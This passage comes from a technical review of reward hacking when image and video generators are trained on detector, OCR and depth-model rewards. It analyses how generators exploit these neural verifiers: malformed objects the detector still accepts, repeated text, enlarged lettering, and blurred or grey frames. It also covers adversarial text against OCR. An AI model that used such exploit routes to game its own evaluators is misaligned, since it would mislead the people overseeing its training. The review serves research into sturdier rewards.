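The distorted rackets mentioned earlier came from the prompt "a photo of a cup above a tennis racket". Models trained with each of the four rewards drew other malformed objects. Some people had duplicated limbs, some objects had overlapping outlines, and one human body had a bear's head.

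### What the reward formula measures

*T2I-R1* also prints a formula for a Grounding DINO reward. If the prompt contains a spatial relation, the reward is

0.6 · R_spatial + 0.4 · (share of the requested objects detected).

R_spatial is 1 if the objects are in the right direction from each other and far enough apart, and 0 if the direction is wrong. If the prompt gives numbers, the reward depends on whether the detected counts match. For all other prompts, the reward is the share of requested objects that the detector finds. The formula Hong and colleagues used must differ in some detail from the printed one, which allows only 0, 0.5 or 1 for a prompt with two objects and no relation, because one of their examples for such a prompt has a score of 0.4.

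This formula does not depend on an object's shape. Suppose one image shows a perfect racket with the cup below it, and another shows a mangled racket with the cup above it. If the detector finds both objects in both images, the first gets 0.4 and the second gets 1. Training then reinforces the second image, including its mangled racket, even though the mangling did not increase the reward.

The formula may even favour fused objects. When two objects are in the right direction but too close together, R_spatial is the overlap of their boxes divided by the total area the boxes cover, so as printed, more overlap earns more reward. A person and a bear whose boxes overlap by 80% would get 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.88, while the same two with no overlap, just short of the required distance, would get 0.4. This may only be an error in the paper's description, but if the code uses the same formula, the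 scoring rule rewards fusion even when the detector makes no mistake.

### The paired test

To test the graders directly, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, and human annotators had judged one clean and the other malformed. The table shows each grader's accuracy, which is how often it scored the clean image higher, with ties counted as half a correct answer. A grader whose scores were unaffected by defects would get about 0.5.

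| Grader | Clean image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |

Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 71% of the pairs. In the 59 pairs where the scores differed, the clean image scored higher 46 times. All else being equal, the detector reward seems to be slightly higher for intact objects, so it is unlikely that the model drew broken rackets because they scored better as rackets.

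"Neglect" seems a better description of most of what Hong and colleagues found than their own, which is that the model exploits a loophole. The pairs show that the detector overlooks defects, but since every pair contains a malformed image by design, they can't show whether training made such images more common. In additional runs with the larger Janus-Pro-7B, they found that none of the four rewards effectively reduced artifacts. That result also fits a model that had these faults from the start and wasn't rewarded for correcting them.

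### Why a detector accepts a broken racket

A detector learns from photographs of real objects. Nearly every racket in them has a normal shape, but the detector must still find it when a player hides half of it or a swing blurs it. The photographs rarely if ever include a two-headed racket labelled "not a racket". Strings and a handle are enough to identify a racket in a real photo, so the detector can learn to find rackets without checking how those parts fit together. This tolerance is an advantage for most uses of a detector.

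Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish two kinds of error that help explain how a malformed object that Grounding DINO accepts differs from an adversarial patch. In the usual, perturbation-based kind, changing the image changes the classifier's output but not the correct label. In the invariance-based kind, the change would lead a person to label the image differently, but the output stays the same. They made images of quite different classes for which an ImageNet classifier returned exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes. They argue that this happens partly because the standard training loss gives a classifier no incentive to use every relevant feature once a few predict the label well.

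A broken racket that scores the same as an intact one is an error of the second kind. The blotch of stripes that a detector labels "tie" is closer to the first kind, because adding the stripes changes the output from "no tie" to "tie". This raises the reward, so training reinforces the stripes. Bending a racket usually leaves the reward unchanged, so bent rackets become more common only by accident or because they appear with something that raises the reward, such as a correctly placed cup.

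It also affects which remedies are likely to work. A second detector can often expose an adversarial patch, but it would probably accept the same broken racket, since training on ordinary photographs doesn't teach it to reject one either. Making the detector more robust to adversarial patterns could even make the problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers. Whether the same is true of object detectors is an open question.

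### Evidence that the images improved

The same paper has evidence that training on Grounding DINO improved the images. Hong and colleagues tested their models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge. One prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, so the image should show mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics, weighted 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the overall score.

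| Training reward | Realism, 1B model | Overall, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Overall, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.329 | 0.517 | 0.469 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.370 | 0.580 | 0.485 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.359 | 0.475 | 0.451 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.379 | 0.570 | 0.516 |

With the detector reward, the 1B model improved overall and in realism. Its aesthetic rating from GPT-4o also rose, from 0.379 to 0.440, even though its Aesthetic Score had fallen during training. If the WISE score is a fair measure of the true objective, the 1B run doesn't meet Hong and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. The 7B run fits the definition better, because its realism fell and its overall score didn't change.

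The detector reward also produced small gains on two other benchmarks. On LMM4LMM, the perception score, which covers clarity, authenticity and aesthetics, rose from 0.406 to 0.423 for the 1B model and from 0.439 to 0.442 for the 7B model. On EvalAlign, the faithfulness score rose from 0.764 to 0.783 for the 1B model.

All three benchmarks used neural networks as judges, and general-purpose vision-language models are poor at spotting malformed objects. In *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro to list the defects in generated images. Among images that human annotators had marked as free of artifacts, GPT-5.4 reported artifacts in 88% and Gemini 3 Pro in 92%. Other people who annotated the same images reported them in only 23%. A judge with so many false alarms may still rank two generators correctly, but a change of 0.03 or 0.05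 in GPT-4o's realism rating is weak evidence either way.

The results are compatible if the 1B model already had several faults before training. Training on detections could have raised the WISE score by making the model draw the requested objects more reliably and in plainer scenes, while leaving many of the objects misshapen. To confirm this, people would have to count malformed objects before and after training.

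### Combining rewards

Jiang and colleagues average several graders, partly to stop the generator from hacking any one of them. The WISE results partly support this approach. For the 7B model, HPS alone lowered the overall score and Grounding DINO alone left it unchanged, but the two together raised it from 0.469 to 0.516. A picture that scores well on HPS by filling the scene with colour loses reward if the detector can no longer find the objects.

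However, combining the graders didn't get rid of the broken objects. Grounding DINO tied on most of the malformed pairs, and HPS did little better than chance. Neither consistently gives a higher reward for an intact racket, so averaging their rewards doesn't either.

Adding graders doesn't always improve the requested content either. In *T2I-R1*, the score for spatial relations rose from 0.206 to 0.304 with the detector alone, to 0.319 when a preference model was added, and to 0.338 when a model that answers questions about the image was added as well. Adding ORM as a fourth reward lowered the score to 0.280, although training with ORM alone had given 0.330. Jiang and colleagues chose the three-reward combination because people rated its visual quality highest.

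### A penalty for artifacts

Hong and colleagues' remedy was to add a grader that looks for defects. Their ArtifactReward uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and needs only about 200 labelled images. It leaves the model's weights alone and improves the question that the model answers:

1. Start by asking whether the image contains artifacts that look unrealistic.
2. Collect labelled images on which the model answers wrongly, analyse the errors, and rewrite the question to address them.
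3. Keep the versions of the question that predict the labels best, and repeat.

One of the resulting questions mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability of the answer "no", relative to "yes" and "no" together:

R = p_no / (p_yes + p_no).

In the paired test, this grader scored the clean image higher in 161 pairs and the malformed image higher in 39, with 2 ties, for an accuracy of 0.80. That figure is inflated if the pairs include images used to tune the question. The next table shows the WISE scores after training with ArtifactReward added to each of the earlier rewards.

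| Training reward, plus ArtifactReward | Realism, 1B model | Overall, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Overall, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.555 | 0.382 | 0.630 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.560 | 0.396 | 0.636 | 0.512 |
| HPS | 0.576 | 0.380 | 0.661 | 0.488 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.577 | 0.401 | 0.647 | 0.523 |

Every score is higher with ArtifactReward than without it, and realism rose the most. Some of the gain in realism is to be expected, since ArtifactReward and WISE use different vision-language models but nearly the same question. With the detector reward, consistency with the prompt, a more independent measure, rose from 0.291 to 0.315 for the 1B model but only from 0.445 to 0.447 for the 7B model. The sample pictures do show fewer distorted objects and more natural colours.

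### Whether a generator can exploit the penalty

ArtifactReward is itself a neural verifier, and it already ranked the malformed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs. It also returns a graded probability, so a generator can move in small steps toward a malformed image that ArtifactReward accepts. The generator might write text into the picture suggesting that the image is correct, as DDPO's model did when it wrote "sixx" above its turtles. More simply, it might leave out whatever ArtifactReward tends to flag.

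*DiffDoctor* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors trained on existing artifact labels flagged even correct hands, because most hands in the training images were malformed. A generator could score well on such a detector by keeping hands out of view. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding real photographs and better-balanced examples, and eventually trained the detector on more than a million images. When they used it to train a generator, image quality collapsed if training went on too long, which they compare to reward hacking. They dealt with this by stopping early or by continuing to train on real images at the same time. But their method follows the detector's gradient, so a generator trained only on scores might train for longer before its image quality collapsed.

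The defect study by Zhang and colleagues compared their method with score-based training on FLUX.1-dev, measuring realism with a separate model that estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. The original generator scored 0.211. Training on ImageDoctor, an existing defect grader, lowered this to 0.201, and training on UnifiedReward, a general quality score, lowered it to 0.149. Their own method raised it to 0.228. It also starts from UnifiedReward but subtracts a penalty only in the parts of the image where a specially trained detector finds a defect, with larger penalties for more serious defects. The detector was trained on about 29,000 annotated images. They report that ImageDoctor, like the early detectors in *DiffDoctor*, tends to flag anatomically correct faces and hands. The ImageDoctor run and their own differ in the grader, the base reward and the use of local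 penalties, so the comparison can't isolate the cause of the higher score.

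## Text recognition as the reward

Text is easier to grade than objects in one respect, because the right answer is a known string that a program can compare letter by letter with the OCR model's output. Generators trained on this reward learned to spell much better. In several runs, they also filled the picture with large, plain lettering. OCR models also overlook malformed letters, much as Grounding DINO overlooks broken rackets.

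### The reward and its substring rule

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on about 20,000 prompts, each with a quoted string that should appear in the image. The reward is the edit-distance formula given earlier, which Zhang and Liu write as

r = 1 − min(d, ℓ)/ℓ,

where ℓ is the target's length and d the edit distance. The substring rule sets d to 0 if the target occurs anywhere in the recognized text.

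One of Zhang and Liu's test strings is "Unlock Secrets", which has 13 letters. If the OCR model reads "Unlock Secrats", one letter is wrong and the reward is 12/13, or about 0.92. If it reads "Unlock Secrets Unlock Secrets Unlock Secrets", the reward is 1 under the substring rule, because the text contains the target. Without that rule, the 26 extra letters would count as errors and the reward would be 0.

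The rule is reasonable for a street scene, where other signs may carry their own text. But it can favour repetition, because only one copy has to be right. Suppose the model spells each copy correctly 19% of the time, independently of the others. At least one of three copies is then correct 47% of the time. When none is correct, the extra letters reduce the reward to 0, so the average reward is 0.47, below the original model's actual 0.54. At a success rate of 64%, three copies would average 0.95, slightly above the trained model's 0.92. Repetition therefore increases the average reward only once the model spells fairly well.

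### What the model learned to spell

Zhang and Liu tested the released model on 200 prompts not used in training, with 32 images per prompt. The mean reward rose from 0.54 to 0.92, and the share of images with full reward rose from 0.19 to 0.64. The table uses the same measures as the GenEval results above.

| Length of target | Original, pass@1 | Trained, pass@1 | Original images needed | Original, pass@32 | Trained, pass@32 |
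|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 13 characters | 0.28 | 0.73 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 14 to 16 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 14 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 17 or more | 0.10 | 0.51 | 11 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| All | 0.19 | 0.64 | 12 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

Liu and colleagues report the mean reward as "accuracy", which rose from 59% to 92% in their own test. That label makes the model sound more reliable than it is. At a mean reward of 0.92, errors average about 8% of the target's length, and more than a third of the images still contain a mistake.

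About 84% of the gain came from strings that the original model could already render correctly at least once in 32 attempts, so training mostly sharpened an existing ability. But the trained model also rendered 37 of the 42 strings that the original never got right. For example, "Unlock Secrets" went from 0 correct images to 28. Success on these 42 strings averaged 35%, compared with 93% on previously unsolved spatial relations. Strings that the original model rendered correctly more often also had higher success rates after training.

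Neither model rendered the other five strings, which include "Mitochondria Powerhouse", "subsequently" and "E=mc²". The verifier may have contributed to the last failure, because even a perfect image fails if the OCR model returns an ordinary 2 instead of a superscript.

This study judged images only with PaddleOCR, an open-source text reader. Under the substring rule, some images counted as correct may also contain extra text.

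### Larger text and emptier pictures

Wang and colleagues, whose GDRO method appeared in the section on GenEval, also trained FLUX.1-dev to render text. In one example, the original model drew slanted, misspelled text. After GDRO training, the spelling was right but the text was still slanted, and the OCR model gave it only 0.50. Flow-GRPO's version scored 1.0 because the text was larger and no longer slanted, but the text dominated the image. In another picture, a map turned into a giant banner and everything on the map disappeared.

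The slanted example shows how false rejects affect what a generator learns. If two images in a group have correct text, one slanted and one straight, the slanted one gets half the reward of the straight one. Training then favours straight text, although a person would accept both. The reward also doesn't depend on the map, so it doesn't fall if the map disappears.

Wang and colleagues asked 21 people to compare the original model and three trained ones on 20 prompts. For each prompt, participants picked the image that best matched the prompt and the one with the best quality, or declared a tie between the trained models. The ratings in the table come from UnifiedReward.

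| Model | OCR score | Alignment rating | Style rating | Votes for prompt match | Votes for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.58 | 3.26 | 3.26 | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 3.28 | 3.24 | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, 160 steps | 0.87 | 3.29 | 3.18 | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 steps | 0.95 | 3.12 | 3.05 | 9.5% | 8.1% |

The same people also judged text accuracy, and 83% of their votes were ties between the three trained models. They could hardly see the improvement in mean score from 0.87 to 0.95, so much of it probably came from making correct text easier for the OCR model to read. But with only 20 prompts, that 0.08 difference is equivalent to fewer than two completely wrong strings.

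Under the text-recognition reward, the prompt-alignment rating fell from 3.29 to 3.12 between steps 160 and 400, whereas in the GenEval runs it kept rising as the images became emptier. The prompts used for text recognition describe a whole scene, so a grader that compares the image with the full prompt can detect that the scene is missing. A second grader for prompt alignment would therefore have given some warning with this reward, unlike with GenEval's.

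### Clipping that didn't restrain the model

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tracked the same process over a training run in *GRPO-Guard*. Text covered more and more of the picture until the images collapsed and the model was optimizing only for spelling. They trained without a KL penalty, so clipping was the main restraint, and they found that it worked on only one side.

For each denoising step, GRPO computes the ratio between the new and old models' probability of taking that step. Two limits apply:

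- If the image scored above its group's average, the update stops pushing once the ratio exceeds 1 + ε.
- If the image scored below average, the update stops once the ratio falls below 1 − ε.

In these runs, ε was 0.0001 for Flow-GRPO. The limits are meant to stop the model from overreacting to a few images in either direction. In a flow model, however, the logarithm of the ratio is

log r = −‖Δμ‖² / (2σ²Δt) − Δμ·n / (σ√Δt),

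where Δμ is the difference between the old and new predictions for the step, n is the random noise drawn at that step, and σ√Δt is the size of the noise. The second term averages zero, but the first can only be zero or negative. The ratio therefore tends to fall below 1, away from the upper limit. When Wang and colleagues counted how often each limit applied, the upper one never did. Nothing capped the push towards high-scoring images, while the lower limit did apply, mainly at the last step.

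Their correction removes the negative term and rescales the rest so that the same limit works for every step. It also evens out the size of the updates, which had differed about twentyfold between steps. To measure the damage, they averaged three image-quality scores, HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, into a "gold score" that equals 1 for the original model. DanceGRPO, in the table, is another adaptation of GRPO to flow models.

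| Generator | Training | OCR score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | none | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev | none | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| | DanceGRPO | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 0.89 | 1.02 |

The "gold" measure is an average of three neural networks, so its name overstates its reliability. But people who compared 100 pairs of images also preferred the corrected method for image quality.

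The OCR reward was the same with and without the correction, and the final OCR scores were almost identical. A high score evidently doesn't require a ruined picture, so most of the damage in these runs came from the optimizer, though the reward gave training no reason to undo it. A KL penalty can also prevent most of the damage. With one, Liu and colleagues reached an OCR score of 0.92 while an automatic quality rating fell only from 4.07 to 4.06. Neither remedy changes what the OCR model accepts, and *GRPO-Guard* acknowledges that better clipping can't remove reward hacking caused by the reward model's own flaws.

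### Readers that correct what they read

*TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such flaws. OCR models and vision-language models often read a malformed letter as the letter it was probably meant to be. They also skip text too blurred or distorted to read. Both flaws can raise the reward. A sign with a broken N still counts as "OPEN", and a line of gibberish below it doesn't lower the reward if the OCR model skips it.

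To measure how well models detect malformed characters, Zhu and colleagues had annotators mark them in generated images. A model's count was close enough if it was between 0.7 and 1/0.7 times the annotators' count. The table gives F1 scores for whole images, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5 | OCR | 0.000 | 0.024 |
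| GOT-OCR-2.0 | OCR | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | vision-language | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| InternVL3-8B | vision-language | 0.183 | 0.153 |
| GPT-5 | vision-language | 0.170 | 0.226 |
| TextPecker, based on Qwen3-VL-8B | trained for this task | 0.862 | 0.925 |

The zeros are less serious than they look, because an ordinary OCR model has no symbol for "malformed" and could hardly pass this test. The scores don't measure how often a model reads a malformed letter as the intended one, which is the error that produces a false accept, but they show that the models' output contains almost no information about letter shapes.

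This follows from what an OCR model is for. A good reader has to cope with shadows, creases and half-hidden letters, so it learns to combine the shapes on the page with its knowledge of which words are likely. In effect, it looks for the text that maximizes

P(image | text) × P(text).

Suppose the last letter on a sign looks twice as much like an M as an N, but "OPEN" is a thousand times more common than "OPEM". The OCR model should then prefer "OPEN" by 500 to 1. That is the right answer when the sign is damaged, but it hides the mistake when the model is grading an image generator. If this account is right, an OCR reward should be stricter with number plates and invented names than with common words, because the model has less information beyond the shapes of the letters.

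### Whether an OCR reward improves the letters anyway

Zhu and colleagues also trained three generators on an ordinary OCR reward and on a reward from TextPecker. TextPecker then estimated the share of malformed characters in the generators' images for 314 English prompts.

| Generator | Before training | OCR reward | TextPecker reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 32.9% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
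| FLUX.1-dev | 32.8% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen-Image | 3.6% | 1.1% | 0.8% |

The OCR reward removed most of the malformed letters, even though OCR models detect them poorly. TextPecker was not used in that training, so it serves as a held-out verifier for the middle column. The result is good evidence that the OCR-trained models learned to draw real letters and not just shapes that an OCR model reads as letters. This is probably because OCR models sometimes misread badly malformed letters, and drawing letters properly is the surest way to avoid that. Enlarging the letters may also have helped, since a generator can form large letters more easily than small ones.

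The last column is less certain, because TextPecker both supplied the reward and scored the result. The English benchmarks also have their own scores, which don't come from TextPecker. On those scores, the TextPecker reward beat the OCR reward in seven of nine comparisons. In one of them, FLUX.1-dev rose from 0.754 to 0.845.

On another benchmark, the two kinds of grader rank two trained versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in opposite orders. Word accuracy is higher for the version trained with TextPecker (0.596 against 0.513), but TextPecker's own score for correct wording is higher for the OCR-trained version (0.671 against 0.593). TextPecker found nearly the same share of malformed characters in both versions' images, so Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that OCR-based scores overrate malformed text doesn't explain the reversal well.

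### Stricter rewards for text

Researchers have tried to close the gaps in the OCR reward in three ways. Sun, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *VAR RL Done Right*, kept an ordinary OCR model but changed the scoring. Their reward is

completeness + similarity − length penalty.

Completeness is the share of target words that the OCR model finds, weighted by its confidence. If a word appears several times, only the lowest confidence counts, so an extra copy never helps. Similarity compares each target word with its closest match. The penalty is 0.6 times the difference in letters between the target and the recognized text, divided by the total number of letters in both.

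TextPecker changes the reader as well as the scoring. Half of its reward depends on the wording: the program pairs each target word with the closest word in the image and counts every word left over as an error. The other half is

1 − 5·N_a/N_P, with a minimum of 0,

where N_a of the N_P characters are malformed. The factor of 5 makes even a single bad letter expensive.

*TextAlign* (Cui, Yang et al., 2026) replaced the OCR model with a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, which answers eight yes/no questions. Two concern the image as a whole: whether readable text is missing, and whether any letters are badly misshapen. Three cover missing, added and replaced words, and three cover the same errors in letters. The reward is the share of questions for which the model reports no defect.

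The next table applies the published formulas to four imaginary images for the target "Unlock Secrets". It assumes that every reader works as intended, and that ordinary OCR has full confidence and reads the malformed letter as correct. Sun and colleagues' reward has a maximum of 2, so the table shows half of it.

| Image | Flow-GRPO | Sun and colleagues | TextPecker | TextAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
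| Correct text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Unlock Secrats" | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Correct text, three times | 1 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| One malformed letter | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

All three alternatives penalize repetition, but only the two with a different reader can penalize a malformed letter. TextAlign's yes/no answers are coarse, so one surplus word lowers the reward as much as fifty would. When the text is long, most images will contain some error of each kind, so the reward may hardly differ between a good attempt and a bad one.

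Sun and colleagues used their reward to train NextFlow, which generates an image as a series of increasingly fine grids of tokens. Its word accuracy on a public benchmark rose from 0.554 to 0.784. They don't report a run without the length penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown. A possible weakness of the reward is that it rises continuously with the OCR model's confidence, so a generator can increase it by making text that is already correct plainer or bolder.

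Zhu and colleagues separated the effect of the scoring rule from that of the model that reads the text. On FLUX.1-dev, the score for correct wording was 0.602 with the ordinary OCR reward. Matching word by word raised it to 0.644, replacing the OCR model with TextPecker raised it to 0.702, and adding the term for malformed letters raised it to 0.719. All these scores come from TextPecker, but they suggest that the scoring rule is worth fixing even for people who keep their OCR model.

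Cui and colleagues tested their models with PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a text-recognition model not used in training. The share of images with exactly the right words rose modestly, from 10.2% to 13.1% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 16.7% to 20.4% for FLUX.1-dev, and from 52.8% to 56.5% for Z-Image-Turbo. General image-quality scores hardly changed, and people preferred the trained models for both the text and how well it fitted the scene. These figures aren't comparable with Flow-GRPO's much larger gain, because Cui and colleagues used different prompts, which include long texts in complex layouts.

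It is less clear whether the question about misshapen letters helped. Removing both whole-image questions lowered the edit-distance score for FLUX.1-dev from 0.608 to 0.584, but one of them only asks whether there is any text, and its removal may explain the drop. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the related Qwen3-VL-8B detected almost no malformed characters. If the newer model is similar, it will usually answer that misshapen letters are fine.

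None of these rewards measures the size of the text or changes to the rest of the picture, so the giant banner that replaced the map could get the maximum score from all of them. Preventing that requires constraining the optimizer or adding another reward for the scene.

### Adversarial images of text

Attackers can fool OCR models much as they fool classifiers. Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2018 that small changes to images of printed text could make a neural OCR system return words with the opposite meaning, while people still read the original words. To fool an OCR reward, a generator trained on it would instead have to produce marks that the OCR model reads as the target text but a person can't.

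Researchers reported no such marks in any of the training runs described here. They did find large text, lost scenery, malformed letters and image noise. TextPecker's results and human judgments of GDRO's images also make it unlikely that false text accounts for much of the gain in OCR scores, although neither was a specific test for it.

Chance alone would almost never produce false text. If a meaningless squiggle were equally likely to be read as any of 26 letters, 13 squiggles would spell "Unlock Secrets" about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. But the reward is graded, so a single squiggle read as the right letter in the right place can raise it by 1/13, and training could build on that.

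The variety of target strings gives better protection. Flow-GRPO's text task has 19,653 training prompts, and a pattern that the OCR model misreads as "Unlock Secrets" is useless for nearly all the others. To fool the OCR model across the whole task, the generator would have to learn a false alphabet, with a separate mark for each letter, and arrange the marks in the right order. It can already draw real letters and only needs to spell better. A detector reward offers less of this protection, because the same pattern that the detector mistakes for a bear could earn reward for both "a photo of a bear" and "a photo of two bears".

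In Zhu and colleagues' runs, the letters became better formed during training. If the reward doesn't penalize a broken N, training could instead have drifted towards shapes that only the OCR model recognizes as an N. Malformed letters are the most likely starting point for such drift, because the generator already draws them and the OCR model already reads some of them as correct.

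## Depth and geometry models as the reward for video

A text reward compares the picture with a known string, but a generated scene has no known correct depth, so a geometry reward can only check whether the video's frames agree with each other. This check can catch common faults, such as a door that slides along its wall as the camera moves. Training on such rewards has made videos more consistent, including by measures the training didn't use. The reported side effects are dull, blurry frames and less motion, and the scoring formulas can cause both even when the depth model makes no mistakes.

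### How a depth model grades a video

The networks behind these rewards estimate depth together with the camera's position and direction. Two of them are VGGT (Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer), which processes a whole set of frames in one pass, and Depth Anything 3. The check then takes three steps:

1. Take a pixel (u, v) in frame i with estimated depth d, and compute the point in space that it shows: X = R_i⁻¹(d·K_i⁻¹[u, v, 1]ᵀ − t_i). K_i describes the lens, and R_i and t_i describe the camera's rotation and position.
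2. Project that point into frame j: [û, v̂, 1]ᵀ = K_j(R_j X + t_j)/Z, where Z is the point's depth as seen from frame j.
3. Compare the result with frame j. The comparison can use the colour at that pixel, its estimated depth, or the place where a tracking program finds the same point. The difference is the reprojection error.

Suppose the lens has a focal length of 500 pixels and a lamp appears 100 pixels right of the centre at a depth of 5 metres. The lamp is then 1 metre to the right of the camera's axis. If the camera moves half a metre to the right, the lamp should appear 50 pixels right of the centre. If the tracker finds it at 60 pixels, the error is 10 pixels.

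A frozen video passes this test perfectly because every point stays where it was. The pass is correct, since a frozen scene is consistent, but a frozen video rarely matches the prompt.

### LoGo's error for each block of space

Ma, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Logo*, trained three video generators that follow a prescribed camera path. One score for a whole video hardly changes when a single door is wrong, so their method, LoGo, scores small parts of the scene separately. It merges the points from selected frames into one cloud P and divides the space into cubes called voxels, each about a tenth as wide as the scene is deep. A typical 240-frame video has about 3,000 of them. The error of voxel i is

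e_i = (1/|S_i|) Σ [ α‖C(P, c_j, x) − I_j(x)‖² + (1 − α)|D(P, c_j, x) − D_j(x)| ],

where the sum runs over S_i, the set of pixels whose points fall inside the voxel. Each pixel has a position x and a frame j. C and D are the colour and depth that the cloud shows at that pixel when projected from the camera's position c_j. I_j(x) is the colour in the generated frame, and D_j(x) is VGGT's depth estimate for it. In words, the error is the average disagreement in colour and depth over all the pixels that show this block of the scene. The weight α was 0.5 for two of the generators. Training then reinforces or discourages each patch of the video according to the voxels visible in it.

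### Why the videos turned blurry and grey

With this local reward alone, the videos became more consistent but lost sharpness and colour. Ma and colleagues call this reward hacking. Smoother edges lower the depth error, and greyer colours lower the colour error.

The colour effect follows from the formula. If a striped curtain shifts slightly between frames, some white pixels land on black ones. Moving every colour halfway towards grey halves the difference between any two colours and cuts the squared error to a quarter, although the curtain still shifts by the same amount. VGGT's depths can all be correct and the score will still be wrong, because the formula treats a faint inconsistency as a small one. This failure is therefore more like that of the substring rule for text than like an adversarial patch. For Lyra2, the third generator, α was lowered to 0.3 to reduce reward hacking.

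Their main remedy was to blend in a global reward based on the average error over the whole video:

r_i = 1/2 + 1/4·clip(z_i) + 1/4·clip(z_global).

Here z_i measures how far the voxel's error lies below average, z_global does the same for the whole video, and the clip function limits each to the range −1 to 1. They also alternated this reward with two others, one for following the camera path and one from HPSv3, a model of human preferences. The table shows the results for the generator Lingbot2. The consistency scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels (dB), where higher means less reprojection error.

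| Training | Consistency with VGGT | Consistency with Depth Anything 3 | HPSv3 | VideoReward quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 16.0 | 5.09 | 0.21 |
| Local reward only | 19.2 | 18.2 | 4.47 | 0.32 |
| Local reward, alternating with the other two | 19.2 | 18.3 | 4.94 | 0.38 |
| Local and global reward, alternating with the other two | 19.0 | 18.2 | 5.18 | 0.37 |

The HPSv3 score recovered partly because the last two runs used HPSv3 as a reward. But between those two runs, adding the global reward still raised the score from 4.94 to 5.18 with almost no loss of consistency. VideoReward, another preference model, wasn't a reward in any of these runs. It rated the local-only videos above the original ones, while HPSv3 rated them well below, so someone who had tracked only VideoReward would have missed the problem.

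Ma and colleagues suspect that badly chosen voxels could also encourage smaller camera turns, because a smaller turn would show less of a large voxel with a high error. When they made the voxels five times wider, the error in camera rotation rose from 9.0 to 14.5 degrees, slightly above the original model's 13.2. But the error was only 10.3 degrees with voxels seven times wider, so it doesn't rise steadily with voxel width, and the explanation remains a guess.

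### Scoring the result with a second depth model

The full method raised Lingbot2's consistency by 2.1 dB as measured with depths from VGGT, and by 2.2 dB with depths from Depth Anything 3, which wasn't used in the reward. The other generators, UniWorld and Lyra2, gained 1.2 dB and 1.3 dB respectively with either depth model. For these measurements, the researchers left each frame out of the point cloud used to check it, because comparing a frame with its own points could inflate its score.

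This makes it unlikely that much of the gain came from patterns that only VGGT misreads. Such patterns would have produced a smaller gain with Depth Anything 3, just as false objects made for one detector usually failed on another. *AdvSplat* (2026) also found weak transfer among three networks that reconstruct scenes from a few photographs. Attacks built on the other networks did far less damage than attacks that queried the target.

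The two depth models could still share errors, as some detectors do, if they rely on the same visual cues.

The second problem is that Ma and colleagues changed the depth model but kept the same comparison. A gain of 2.2 dB means the mean squared error fell by about 40%. If the measure used colour alone, moving every colour 22% of the way to grey would produce the same gain, whichever depth model was used. The local-only run shows that this matters in practice, because it also gained 2.2 dB with Depth Anything 3 while its HPSv3 score fell from 5.09 to 4.47.

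Epipolar error is more informative here because it doesn't compare colours. It uses the fact that, once the camera's movement is known, a point in one frame must lie on a particular line in another. It needs matching points but no depth estimates. For Lingbot2, it fell 26%, from 1.507 to 1.111. Together with the agreement between the depth models, this is good evidence that the scenes became more stable, though blur could affect which points the program matches.

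### Three other reward designs

Three other studies built rewards from the same components. *VIGOR* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of individual points. *GeoFlow* (Ackermann, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares the motion between neighbouring frames with the motion the camera should cause. *VGGRPO* (An, Kupyn and colleagues, 2026) compares depths and also rewards a smooth camera path. Some measure of motion fell in all three studies.

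| Reward | Geometry model | What it compares | Motion before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | VGGT | Projected and tracked positions of selected points | Dynamic degree 27.3%, then 15.6%, finally 25.8% |
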